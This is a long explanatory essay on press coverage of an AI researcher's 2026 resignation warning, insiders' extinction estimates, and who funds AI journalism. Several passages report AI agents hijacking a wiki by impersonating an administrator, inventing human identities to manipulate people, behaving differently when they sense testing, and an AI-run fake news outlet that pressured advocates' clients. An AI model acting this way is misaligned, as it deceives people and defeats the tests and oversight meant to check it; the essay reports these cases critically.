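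By early September there were two more incidents to report. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to help each other with tasks. They posed as one of its administrators by registering the same name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents had invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

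Moody dislikes headlines about agents going "rogue" because the word treats software as a person. It also suggests a rebellion, which the advocates' argument has never required. An agent that takes over a website because this helps with its task is a small, real example of instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek the same useful things whatever the goal. But hijacking a wiki is a long way from killing everyone. A reporter could have explained both points in two sentences, which would have prepared readers for September much better than the word "rogue" did.

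### Seven posts and the replies

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He announced his resignation in seven posts. In the first, he said he had spent three years on this research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither was acting responsibly. TechSpot reported his warning that AI systems would soon be "superhuman" and able to hack anything. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He said executives softened this in public but admitted their fear in private.

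*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published by The Next Web, is one of the most careful early accounts. Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and he didn't think private companies should be making that decision alone. According to Zeteo, he told CNN the next night that he was scared of people using AI to "make itself more intelligent", not of what the models could do now.

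Former employees had said similar things. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembered hearing in 2023 about an ex-OpenAI engineer who was certain runaway self-improvement was months away. Newport found the replies from people still at Anthropic more shocking. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

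Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He said developers continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. He added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Several writers then mixed up two deadlines. Coxon described a belief about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger gave a probability for the next ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with all three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Leong's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (2026) attributed Hubinger's date to Coxon. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years, and the same every year,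 the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. A reader who applied the 10% to the earlier date would more than double that chance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that he told CNN this on 13 September. The day before, Amodei had published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But Coxon thought that making AI safe might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A headline saying only that Amodei agreed with Coxon would leave out this difference, which was the only part of the exchange that a government could act on.

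Some people suspected that Hubinger's post was marketing. Axios reported that it was widely seen as either a terrible gaffe or a calculated use of fear, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios also pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei had been giving similar odds for years, which counts against the idea that someone invented the number for the share sale. It would also be odd to try to impress investors by announcing that the company had no plan for the biggest danger it faces.

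Axios also asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains well why people outside the industry were horrified, but it is less useful for understanding the number. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate about a machine nobody has built, whereas an aircraft engineer could base one on tests and past crashes.

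### Whistleblower, doomsayer or psyop?

Axios took Coxon seriously from the start, but it also called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", a caveat that few other outlets printed. It still thought ignoring them would be reckless, because the people giving them see models that the public doesn't, and because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened to its reporters over several months. Those conversations are better evidence of what insiders think than one man's posts.

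On 9 September, the day after the resignation, Mills interviewed Coxon for Axios in *Scoop* (2026). The headline called him a "whistleblower" who had given up his equity. According to Karl Bode, the New York Times went further, telling listeners about a whistleblower's "rebellion" that would "change everything".

Other outlets chose less flattering names for Coxon. The Information titled a newsletter *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. In Gizmodo, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) mocked him as an overnight sensation who had a Wikipedia article within a day. Readers who saw only that headline would have missed Coxon's best defense, which Pearl gave in the opening paragraph: he would not profit if his warnings raised Anthropic's value.

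Three days after the resignation, the podcast All-In released an episode titled "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" (A psyop, or psychological operation, is a campaign to manipulate what people believe.) The podcast is hosted by four venture capitalists and favors rapid, unregulated growth in AI. Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Coxon was part of an effort to sink the industry, and Jason Calacanis wondered whether he was "a rogue agent". David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, said the groups behind such warnings wanted "a federal department of AI". Columbia Journalism Review quotes no evidence from them for a plot. But Sacks did ask the right question when he said the media were calling Coxon a whistleblower, "but what evidence has he brought forward that we didn't have?"

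Conservative journalists also looked for a hidden story behind the resignation. On 10 September, the website Townhall published Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, under a headline saying the story had become "a Lot More Complicated".

Sacks called the warning "all just vibes". Bode (2026), who writes about the tech industry from the left and would agree with Sacks on very little, also complained about the lack of evidence. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, he blamed the whole news cycle on Coxon's "vibes" and baseless comments by chief executives, and said that Coxon and others had offered "zero evidence" that software was about to become sentient and kill everyone.

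Bode attacks a claim that Coxon doesn't seem to have made. Coxon told CNN that today's models were not what frightened him, and advocates argue that a machine can be dangerous without feelings or malice. Bode makes a stronger point when he cites Coxon's interview on Fox News, in which Coxon said that Trump could make a good deal with China and that people had overplayed global warming doomsday scenarios. Bode concludes that Coxon may not be "a reliable narrator". It's fair to ask how Coxon judges other catastrophes, because he was asking people to trust his judgment about this one and hadn't published a proof or a document.

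Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, ran a post on 6 October asking who was behind the "existential risk" scare. Its writer returned to the subject two days later in *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, after a friend objected that strange people can be right. The writer agreed. The friend had recommended a report by RAND, a think tank with close ties to the US government. The writer thought the report was sensible in its main proposals, which were to make sure new systems are safe before building or releasing them and to give public institutions a say. But the report's footnotes led overwhelmingly to Bostrom, MacAskill, Yudkowsky, Ord and the institutes around them.

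This is a good check, because if ten reports cite the same four people, a reader has only four sources. The overlap doesn't show that the four are wrong, and the writer doesn't claim it does. The writer no longer trusts the advocates but can't say whom to trust instead, and calls the analysis "very incomplete". Linehan had complained in the Irish Times two weeks earlier that the coverage left readers short of answers, and this writer admits to having the same problem.

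### How long was he there, and what did he give up?

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He had spent the rest of his three years in pretraining research at OpenAI, which he left earlier in 2026, as The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported. His wording, "three years doing pretraining research at both", is accurate but easy to misread. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, referred to what a former Anthropic researcher had seen "in 3 years of working at the lab", as if he had spent all three there.

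Coxon says he spent four months at Anthropic, but his critics think it was less. According to paddo, the Daily Caller reported that he had joined in July, and some people said he had stayed six weeks. These accounts can't all be right, because someone who joined on 1 July would have been there for just over two months. Only Anthropic's records would settle it. By any of these accounts, most of his experience was at OpenAI, but the headlines named Anthropic.

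Leong's headline wrongly calls him a safety researcher. He helped to make the models more capable, which arguably makes his resignation more striking but also means that he had less direct knowledge than Hubinger of whether Anthropic's safety work was succeeding.

The story about Coxon's shares changed as other journalists repeated it. He told Mills that Anthropic employees must stay six months before their stock vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and that he left two months short. He therefore gave up the prospect of shares, as Pearl reported. But Fortune (2026) wrote that he "gave up his shares", which suggests that he already owned them, and praised him for backing his views with his own money.

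Coxon still made a real sacrifice. A man who cared mainly about money would have waited another two months, particularly with a huge share sale coming. The timing of his departure is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was correct.

He also still has equity in OpenAI, so his statement to Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation was true but didn't cover all his interests. It is hard to say how the OpenAI stake would influence him, because it would lose value if governments banned the development of more capable models but might gain if customers and investors left Anthropic for OpenAI. Bode writes that Coxon had already made "a small fortune" but gives no figure.

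### What evidence did he offer?

Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe is the best supported. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed it under their own names, and in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Marks's remark that senior people worry more is less well supported, since it is one employee's impression.

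Coxon offered much less to show that his colleagues are right. He told Mills that models "know when they're being tested" and think about it, which he called a daily fact of working with them. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass every safety check. Other people can examine this claim, and the UK AI Security Institute is among those who have. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it replayed the scenario in which an agent had misbehaved and found that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested. Coxon also pointed to the summer's break-ins, which were already public.

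The researcher said neither company was acting responsibly, but he gave no example from Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". His charge is consistent with this if joining the race is itself irresponsible, but that is an argument about policy, which anyone could have made without working at Anthropic.

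"Zero evidence" is too strong a description of everything Coxon said, but it is roughly fair for the claim that alarmed people most, that AI may kill everyone within a few years. The reasoning for that claim had appeared in books and papers long before he resigned, and reporters could do little to test it in a story about his resignation.

Fortune had a more practical complaint. Its reporter wanted to know what ordinary people should do, and found that Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers, asking them to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". He had mentioned a temporary ban, but that would be up to governments. He had less to offer worried people outside AI companies and government.

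### Who booked the interviews?

On 24 September Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent AI safety advocates. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organizations. SmokingJoe (2026), a user of the conservative forum Free Republic, reposted the publication's summary as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

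Pirate Wires attributes its account of the booking to unnamed "familiar sources". It also quotes one unnamed source "who had direct knowledge" as saying that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

The part about Soares matters more. A person whose post gets 100 million views might reasonably accept a publicist's help the next morning, but if the firm had already booked Soares, someone must have told it what was coming. The timing also determines whether Coxon misled anyone when he denied having outside help. The denial was false if DEY. was already working with him, but it could have been true if the firm started later.

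The evidence that Coxon planned his exit is firmer. According to paddo, skeptics noticed that a Wall Street Journal exclusive quoting him appeared 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He had evidently spoken to the newspaper beforehand. Paddo compares this to a press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time. Embargoes are rarely a sign of conspiracy, and companies use them for product launches.

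Ben Goertzel, who once worked for Yudkowsky's institute, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that he took the story at face value until his son looked into it. Goertzel came to see Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who belonged to an organized movement before either company hired him, and whose friends in effective altruism knew how to get press attention. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

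If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon was already alarmed when he arrived, and reporters who wrote that he quit in alarm at what he saw had the story partly backward. That would be worth telling readers because it would make Coxon a less independent witness, though it wouldn't affect Hubinger's statement about Anthropic's lack of a plan. Neither Goertzel's argument nor the report about DEY. shows that anyone paid Coxon to say things he doesn't believe.

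### Does "whistleblower" fit?

A whistleblower is usually someone who reveals wrongdoing or danger that their organization has hidden. Frances Haugen, for example, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which let reporters read the company's own research on what its products did to teenagers. Coxon published no documents and accused nobody of breaking a rule.

An engineer who saw a cracked beam could blow the whistle by describing it, even without a document. The US law that protects federal employees who speak out covers, among other things, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Coxon worked for private companies, so that law doesn't apply to him, but its wording is a useful test. The danger he describes is substantial but not specific, because he didn't point to a particular model, decision or failed test at Anthropic that the public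 didn't know about.

The best argument for the label is that Coxon revealed what executives say in private, which they might have preferred to keep private. But he was revealing how strongly people felt about a danger they had already acknowledged. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, and Coxon told Mills that industry leaders were "on record" about it.

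"Dissenter" or "a researcher who resigned in protest" would have been more accurate than "whistleblower". Readers expect a whistleblower to have proof of misconduct, so when none appeared, Sacks could cite its absence to dismiss the warning altogether. Hubinger's reply was the more valuable disclosure because he runs the relevant team. When he says that the team has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing his own work rather than guessing about the future.

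### Why this resignation and not the earlier ones?

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026, and got about a million. By 13 September Coxon had 169 million, according to paddo, about 28 times as many as Leike. (Views aren't people. X can count the same person more than once, so the Associated Press story's description of posts "seen by 100 million people" goes too far.)

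Lichtenberg, writing in Fortune, thinks the public was more willing to listen. Opposition to data centers had become a majority view in February and March, and by September 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried that electricity rates would rise. People who already resent AI companies over their power bills may be quicker to believe the companies are reckless about other things. Politicians also reacted faster. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development.

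Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. In a related process, the information cascade, people copy each other's choices. If two diners pick the restaurant on the left, a third who has heard that the other is better may still follow them, and a fourth then learns nothing from the third diner's choice. Both cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's large audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma.

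Paddo prefers an explanation by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the episode a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately admit to it once they see others doing so. The difference matters to a reporter because strangers who repeat Coxon's post add nothing to the evidence, while each Anthropic researcher who speaks up under their own name tells the public something new about what insiders think. Both were probably happening in the same week. A journalist trying to judge the warning should have counted the handful of researchers and ignored the 169 million views.

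Another difference, according to Fortune (2026), is that most earlier public rebukes of this kind had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic had long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so a resignation there was more surprising and therefore more newsworthy.

### What later reporting added

Coxon stayed in the news through October. IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) paired his warnings with a Daily Show segment in which Stewart challenged a voluntary safety accord between the Trump administration and AI companies. Two days later, IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026) reported that Coxon was proposing AI rules for New York City. By then he was campaigning for specific policies, which reporters could examine like anyone else's.

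Bode had written in September that "nothing changed", and predicted that no regulation in the public interest would follow. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so public opinion was not the obstacle.

Axios published the most important later story, which did not depend on Coxon, on 24 November 2026. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, the companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

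Axios again relied on insiders, and outsiders can't inspect unreleased models, but these claims are more specific than Coxon's. They concern existing models and tests the companies have already run, so an independent evaluator with access could check them. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. In September Coxon had said that he hadn't seen Anthropic cut corners but was worried about what it would do under pressure. After the November report, journalists could ask more useful questions about what happened in those tests and who outside the companies had seen the results.

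## Who pays for coverage of AI risk, and does the money shape it?

Axios, whose November story described employees afraid of their own companies' models, has a business deal with one of those companies, OpenAI. OpenAI gets access to part of the Axios archive and has helped pay for Axios to open in several more cities, according to a disclosure at the end of Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The deal evidently didn't stop Axios from publishing the November story, which OpenAI must have disliked. Many other newsrooms that cover AI get help from the companies building it or from philanthropists who fear it, and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, has had help from both.

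### The Tarbell Center

Much of the argument about philanthropists' money concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that mainly funds journalists. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months and then work for nine months as reporters in a newsroom such as TIME, CBS News or MIT Technology Review. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 if they are senior, so the newsroom gets a reporter covering AI without paying the salary.

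Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, shows that Tarbell has received about $26 million. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it, or $23.1 million. This is the new name of Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.1 million, and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave about $590,000. The Future of Life Institute, whose gift has caused the most trouble, gave $150,000, or 0.6%. (Tallinn also co-founded the institute, so people connected with it have given more than that figure suggests.)

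Some of these donors also have links to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to the company. So when a Tarbell fellow investigates OpenAI, the center's biggest donors are worried about OpenAI's technology and also close to its main rival.

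Tarbell says it has an editorial firewall. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows answer to editors at their host newsrooms. Nobody seems to have produced an example of a donor changing a story.

But a firewall only restricts what happens after a fellow arrives in the newsroom. By then, the Tarbell Center has helped choose the fellow and spent three months teaching them about AI. In a fundraising appeal, Tarbell said newsrooms will probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, partly because journalists are skeptical that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. Tarbell also wants AI reporting to be at least as urgent as climate reporting. A climate journalism fund would presumably also treat a reporter's doubts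 about warming as a gap in their knowledge. Whether Tarbell's course corrects ignorance or passes on a belief depends on how strong the case for AI risk is, and readers rely on these same reporters to help them judge that case.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety lab Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell partly because its fellows had interviewed him. He said they had read the paper and often asked critical questions. That is a good sign about their work, but it also means a source was helping to pay for reporters who might quote him again. Tarbell later returned the full $28,650 it had raised through that fundraising appeal because the platform that hosted it had hired Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleague.

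In October 2026 Tarbell moved from paying reporters to paying newsrooms on a much larger scale. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) broke the news of a $10 million fund that will run to the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR will also get $250,000 for a desk that covers politics, money and power. Together these are nearly twice the roughly $400,000 Tarbell had committed in grants over the previous four years.

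Roose had published his own p(doom) a year before the grant, so the grant can't have caused it. A donor can still increase coverage without changing any journalist's mind, by paying those who already take the subject seriously to do more.

### NBC and the subpoenas

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*. At least seven nonprofits said in the article that they had received subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, in OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. They called the demands overly broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this. According to The Decoder, he said the company wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

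OpenAI then complained privately to NBC. Tani reported in December of that year that the complaint was about who had paid the reporter, not the story's accuracy. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also one of Tarbell's donors, and NBC quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson said it was "telling" that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings.

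OpenAI had a point about the missing disclosure, because readers would want to know that a group with a grievance in the story had helped fund the reporter's salary, however small its share. But the institute made its gift in 2024, according to civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, so it can't have been given for this story. The funding also doesn't show that any of the seven nonprofits was wrong about the subpoenas.

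It also seems unlikely that the money created the story. Fortune (2025) had already reported on 10 October that Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of a three-person nonprofit called Encode, was accusing OpenAI of intimidation. His posts had gone viral, and most technology desks would have wanted to follow them up. (Fortune is now one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so it would make a less independent comparison today.)

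Tani had trouble finding anyone neutral to comment. He emailed a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media, who declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved. Semafor, where Tani is media editor, once had a Tarbell fellow itself, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

### Earlier grants, and Politico's investigation

Vox started its Future Perfect section in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Its writers borrowed effective altruism's way of ranking problems, which made it one of the few sections at large news sites that regularly covered AI risk before ChatGPT. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded it a grant for a reporting project, and Vox paused the project when FTX collapsed. The same foundation had promised ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biological threats, another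 of effective altruists' main concerns. Bankman-Fried had also invested in Semafor, which raised $19 million from other investors to replace his money, according to Wikipedia's article *Semafor (website)*.

Future Perfect's Kelsey Piper nevertheless published Bankman-Fried's damaging messages about ethics. This shows that a journalist can embarrass a donor, but by then Bankman-Fried had no money left to give. A harder test is whether the outlets he funded investigated him while he was rich. Few did, but few outlets without his money did either, so the lack of investigation isn't good evidence that his funding prevented it.

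Other journalists were examining effective altruists' money by 2023. Politico reported that year on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Politico said that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the institute. As with Tarbell, a donor pays the salary of a knowledgeable person at a short-staffed institution. The Senate version arguably deserves more scrutiny, because Senate aides' advice, unlike reporters' work, usually isn't made public under their names. According to Tani, Politico's stories bothered Open Philanthropy, which in 2025 hired more political communications staff and changed its name.

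Philanthropists who prefer other stories about AI also fund journalism. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announced grants of up to $25,000 each to nine journalists, who will report on surveillance, government algorithms and the building of data centers. In the announcement, the center complained of Big Tech "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives", so its fellows, like Tarbell's, know what their funder thinks. The nine grants total at most $225,000, less than Tarbell is giving to one desk at NPR.

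### What the AI companies pay for

AI companies also have money to spend on media, and in April 2026 OpenAI bought the daily talk show TBPN. The Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to PPC Land. Even $100 million would be nearly four times everything Tarbell has ever received. OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and keep its editorial independence, and Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on us". But according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs. His job gives him an obvious interest in how people talk about the company.

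Owners don't always get favorable coverage. CoinDesk, which belonged to a cryptocurrency investment group, published the report that started the run on FTX, and the crash that followed badly damaged that group. But CoinDesk employed investigative reporters. Columbia Journalism Review describes TBPN as "market-minded" and close to the AI companies' own views on regulation, so OpenAI probably had little to fear from it in the first place.

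The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, makes its own program, *The a16z Show*. Columbia Journalism Review says the show offers "grandiloquent pronouncements about the utopian possibilities of AI". The title includes the firm's abbreviated name, so audiences can easily tell who pays for it.

OpenAI has given local news both cash and credits for its products. In 2023 it gave $5 million of each to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms, and it later renewed the deal with another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits. In September 2026 it added $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for a program that places AI engineers in local newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). These gifts total $28 million, slightly more than Tarbell's total, but nearly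 half is in credits, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Also in September 2026, OpenAI offered more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to students and staff at two leading journalism schools, those of the City University of New York and Northwestern (OpenAI, 2026).

These programs mostly pay newsrooms to use AI for jobs such as translation, data analysis and fundraising, not to write about it. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to accept the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports, a rule much like Tarbell's. Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the Lenfest program as a technology director at ProPublica, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt he had to be less careful about AI. His account is reassuring about how ProPublica adopted the tools, but it doesn't address how its reporters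 cover OpenAI. A small paper that depends on one company for its software, training and engineer might hesitate to investigate that company, even if the company never asks for anything.

Licensing deals involve the most money. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) counts more than 40 agreements between publishers and AI companies. The largest, between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, is reportedly worth over $250 million over five years. One year of that deal, about $50 million, is roughly twice what Tarbell has received in total. The Atlantic and Vox Media signed with OpenAI in the same month, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. OpenAI gets articles for its money, but a publisher that wants to renew has a reason to stay on good terms. The New York Times has the opposite interest, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

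### The reporter who didn't exist

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a Michael Chen, who wanted a comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked loaded questions and would accept only written answers. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software.

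Johnston ran Acutus's 94 articles through a program that detects AI writing, and it classed only three as written by humans. Such programs can make mistakes, but he also found better evidence in the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers. The code included a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask. Acutus published 42 of the articles even though an automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision. A Harvard professor had given Acutus an interview, believing that independent journalists ran it.

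Some of what Acutus did was nastier than publishing a bad article. For a story about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, it contacted the clients of his video business and asked whether they knew what he had said about data centers and whether they would keep working with him. PauseAI, a campaign group, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had written to it as well.

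The evidence about who was behind Acutus points more strongly to Novus, a public relations firm, than to OpenAI. Only four posts on X had linked to the site, and Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, had written or shared two of them. Many of the articles also suited Novus's clients, which include Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future, a political fund with $125 million to spend against state regulation of AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a main donor to the fund. But Novus could work for Targeted Victory without working on Acutus for it, and only about 14 of the site's 94 articles were about AI. Johnston found no payment from Leading the Future or OpenAI to Acutus.

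Johnston wrote that the fund "appears" to be paying for the site, and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the link "not a smoking gun". Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies, wrote with less caution in a press release that Johnston had exposed Leading the Future as being "behind a fake news site". OpenAI has said that it doesn't direct the fund and that no outside political group speaks for the company, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

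Johnston is not neutral either, since The Midas Project was one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. Other people could check his findings about the code by looking at it themselves, but his theory about the money requires more trust in him.

Acutus failed as propaganda. It had almost no readers, and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found that by August it had published nothing since the exposure. Paying influencers may be more effective. According to Tech Oversight, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future had used go-betweens to recruit left-leaning family and lifestyle influencers, without disclosing who was funding the ads.

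### What would show that money changes coverage?

Donors can influence coverage by choosing which topics to fund, even if they never see the stories before publication, and the usual standards for nonprofit news allow this. AJI, the institute that publishes the news site NOTUS, follows a common rule that donors may pay for coverage of a particular subject but may not review or influence the content. Funding a subject can come close to influencing the content. Smith (2023) reported that the charity arm of the conservative Daily Caller had offered donors the chance to "propose topics". Tarbell's new fund has its own priorities, including how AI companies and their political allies influence regulation. If the fund works, it will influence coverage by increasing the number of stories about AI lobbying, even if every story is true.

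Funders' influence on who gets quoted would be easier to measure. Suppose 30% of a fellow's stories quote someone whose organization shares a donor with Tarbell, compared with 15% for staff reporters on the same desk. The gap might show bias, or only that editors give the fellow the stories about AI safety. A fairer test would compare how fellows and other reporters covered the same events, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation. It would also record who arranged the interviews, since a publicist reportedly booked some of Coxon's.

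Nobody can count the stories that were never written, but a researcher could check whether fellows investigate Anthropic and Coefficient Giving as often as they investigate OpenAI. Tani says that fellows have produced real scoops and that some of their stories were critical of Anthropic, though he doesn't say how many.

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* comes closest to a measurement in the dispute over Tarbell, but it falls well short of one. The newspaper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent topics, but it printed no counts and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Reporters hired to cover AI would probably write about regulation whoever paid them. The review's examples also fit its theory badly. They include deepfakes, cheating, chatbots that encourage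 self-harm and the energy use of data centers, subjects that critics of the extinction story usually want covered more.

Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and Coefficient Giving mainly funds, ran a harsh review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is good evidence that the money doesn't buy praise for Yudkowsky. But Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states as a core view that AI may pose "significant societal-scale risks", though the outlet's writers are free to disagree about nearly everything else. Money is probably more likely to affect an outlet's starting assumptions than its verdict on a particular book.

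TBPN would be the easiest case to test, because OpenAI bought it on a known date. Someone could count the critical guests and the hard questions about OpenAI in the six months before the purchase and the six months after, then compare the results with those for a similar show that nobody bought.

### Should each article name the funder?

The main argument for disclosing funding inside an article is that readers see it when they need it. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, and Poynter, a journalism institute, lists donors of $50,000 or more. Hardly anyone reading a news story will look at such a list, particularly if they don't know the reporter has an outside funder. Adding a sentence at the end of the story takes almost no effort, and it also protects the newsroom. OpenAI would have had much less to complain about if NBC had printed its note on the first day.

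But a disclosure can make sound reporting look tainted and give the subject of a story an excuse not to respond to it. It is also hard to know how much to disclose. An Atlantic article about AI might have to mention the magazine's deal with OpenAI, the writer's other grants and perhaps the writer's p(doom), and readers soon learn to skip a disclosure that appears under every article. A short note can also mislead. NBC's note, as the Washington Examiner describes it, named the Future of Life Institute, which provided 0.6% of Tarbell's funding. Coefficient Giving provided 89% and has ties to OpenAI's rival, which seems at least as relevant to a story about OpenAI.

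A sensible compromise is for newsrooms to say in every article that an outside organization pays the reporter, and to name the donors when they, or companies they have ties to, have a stake in the story. Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but making disclosure a condition of the grant would be stronger. The same rule should apply to the industry's critics. One reader who admired Johnston's investigation of Acutus suggested that he say who he was and who funded him.

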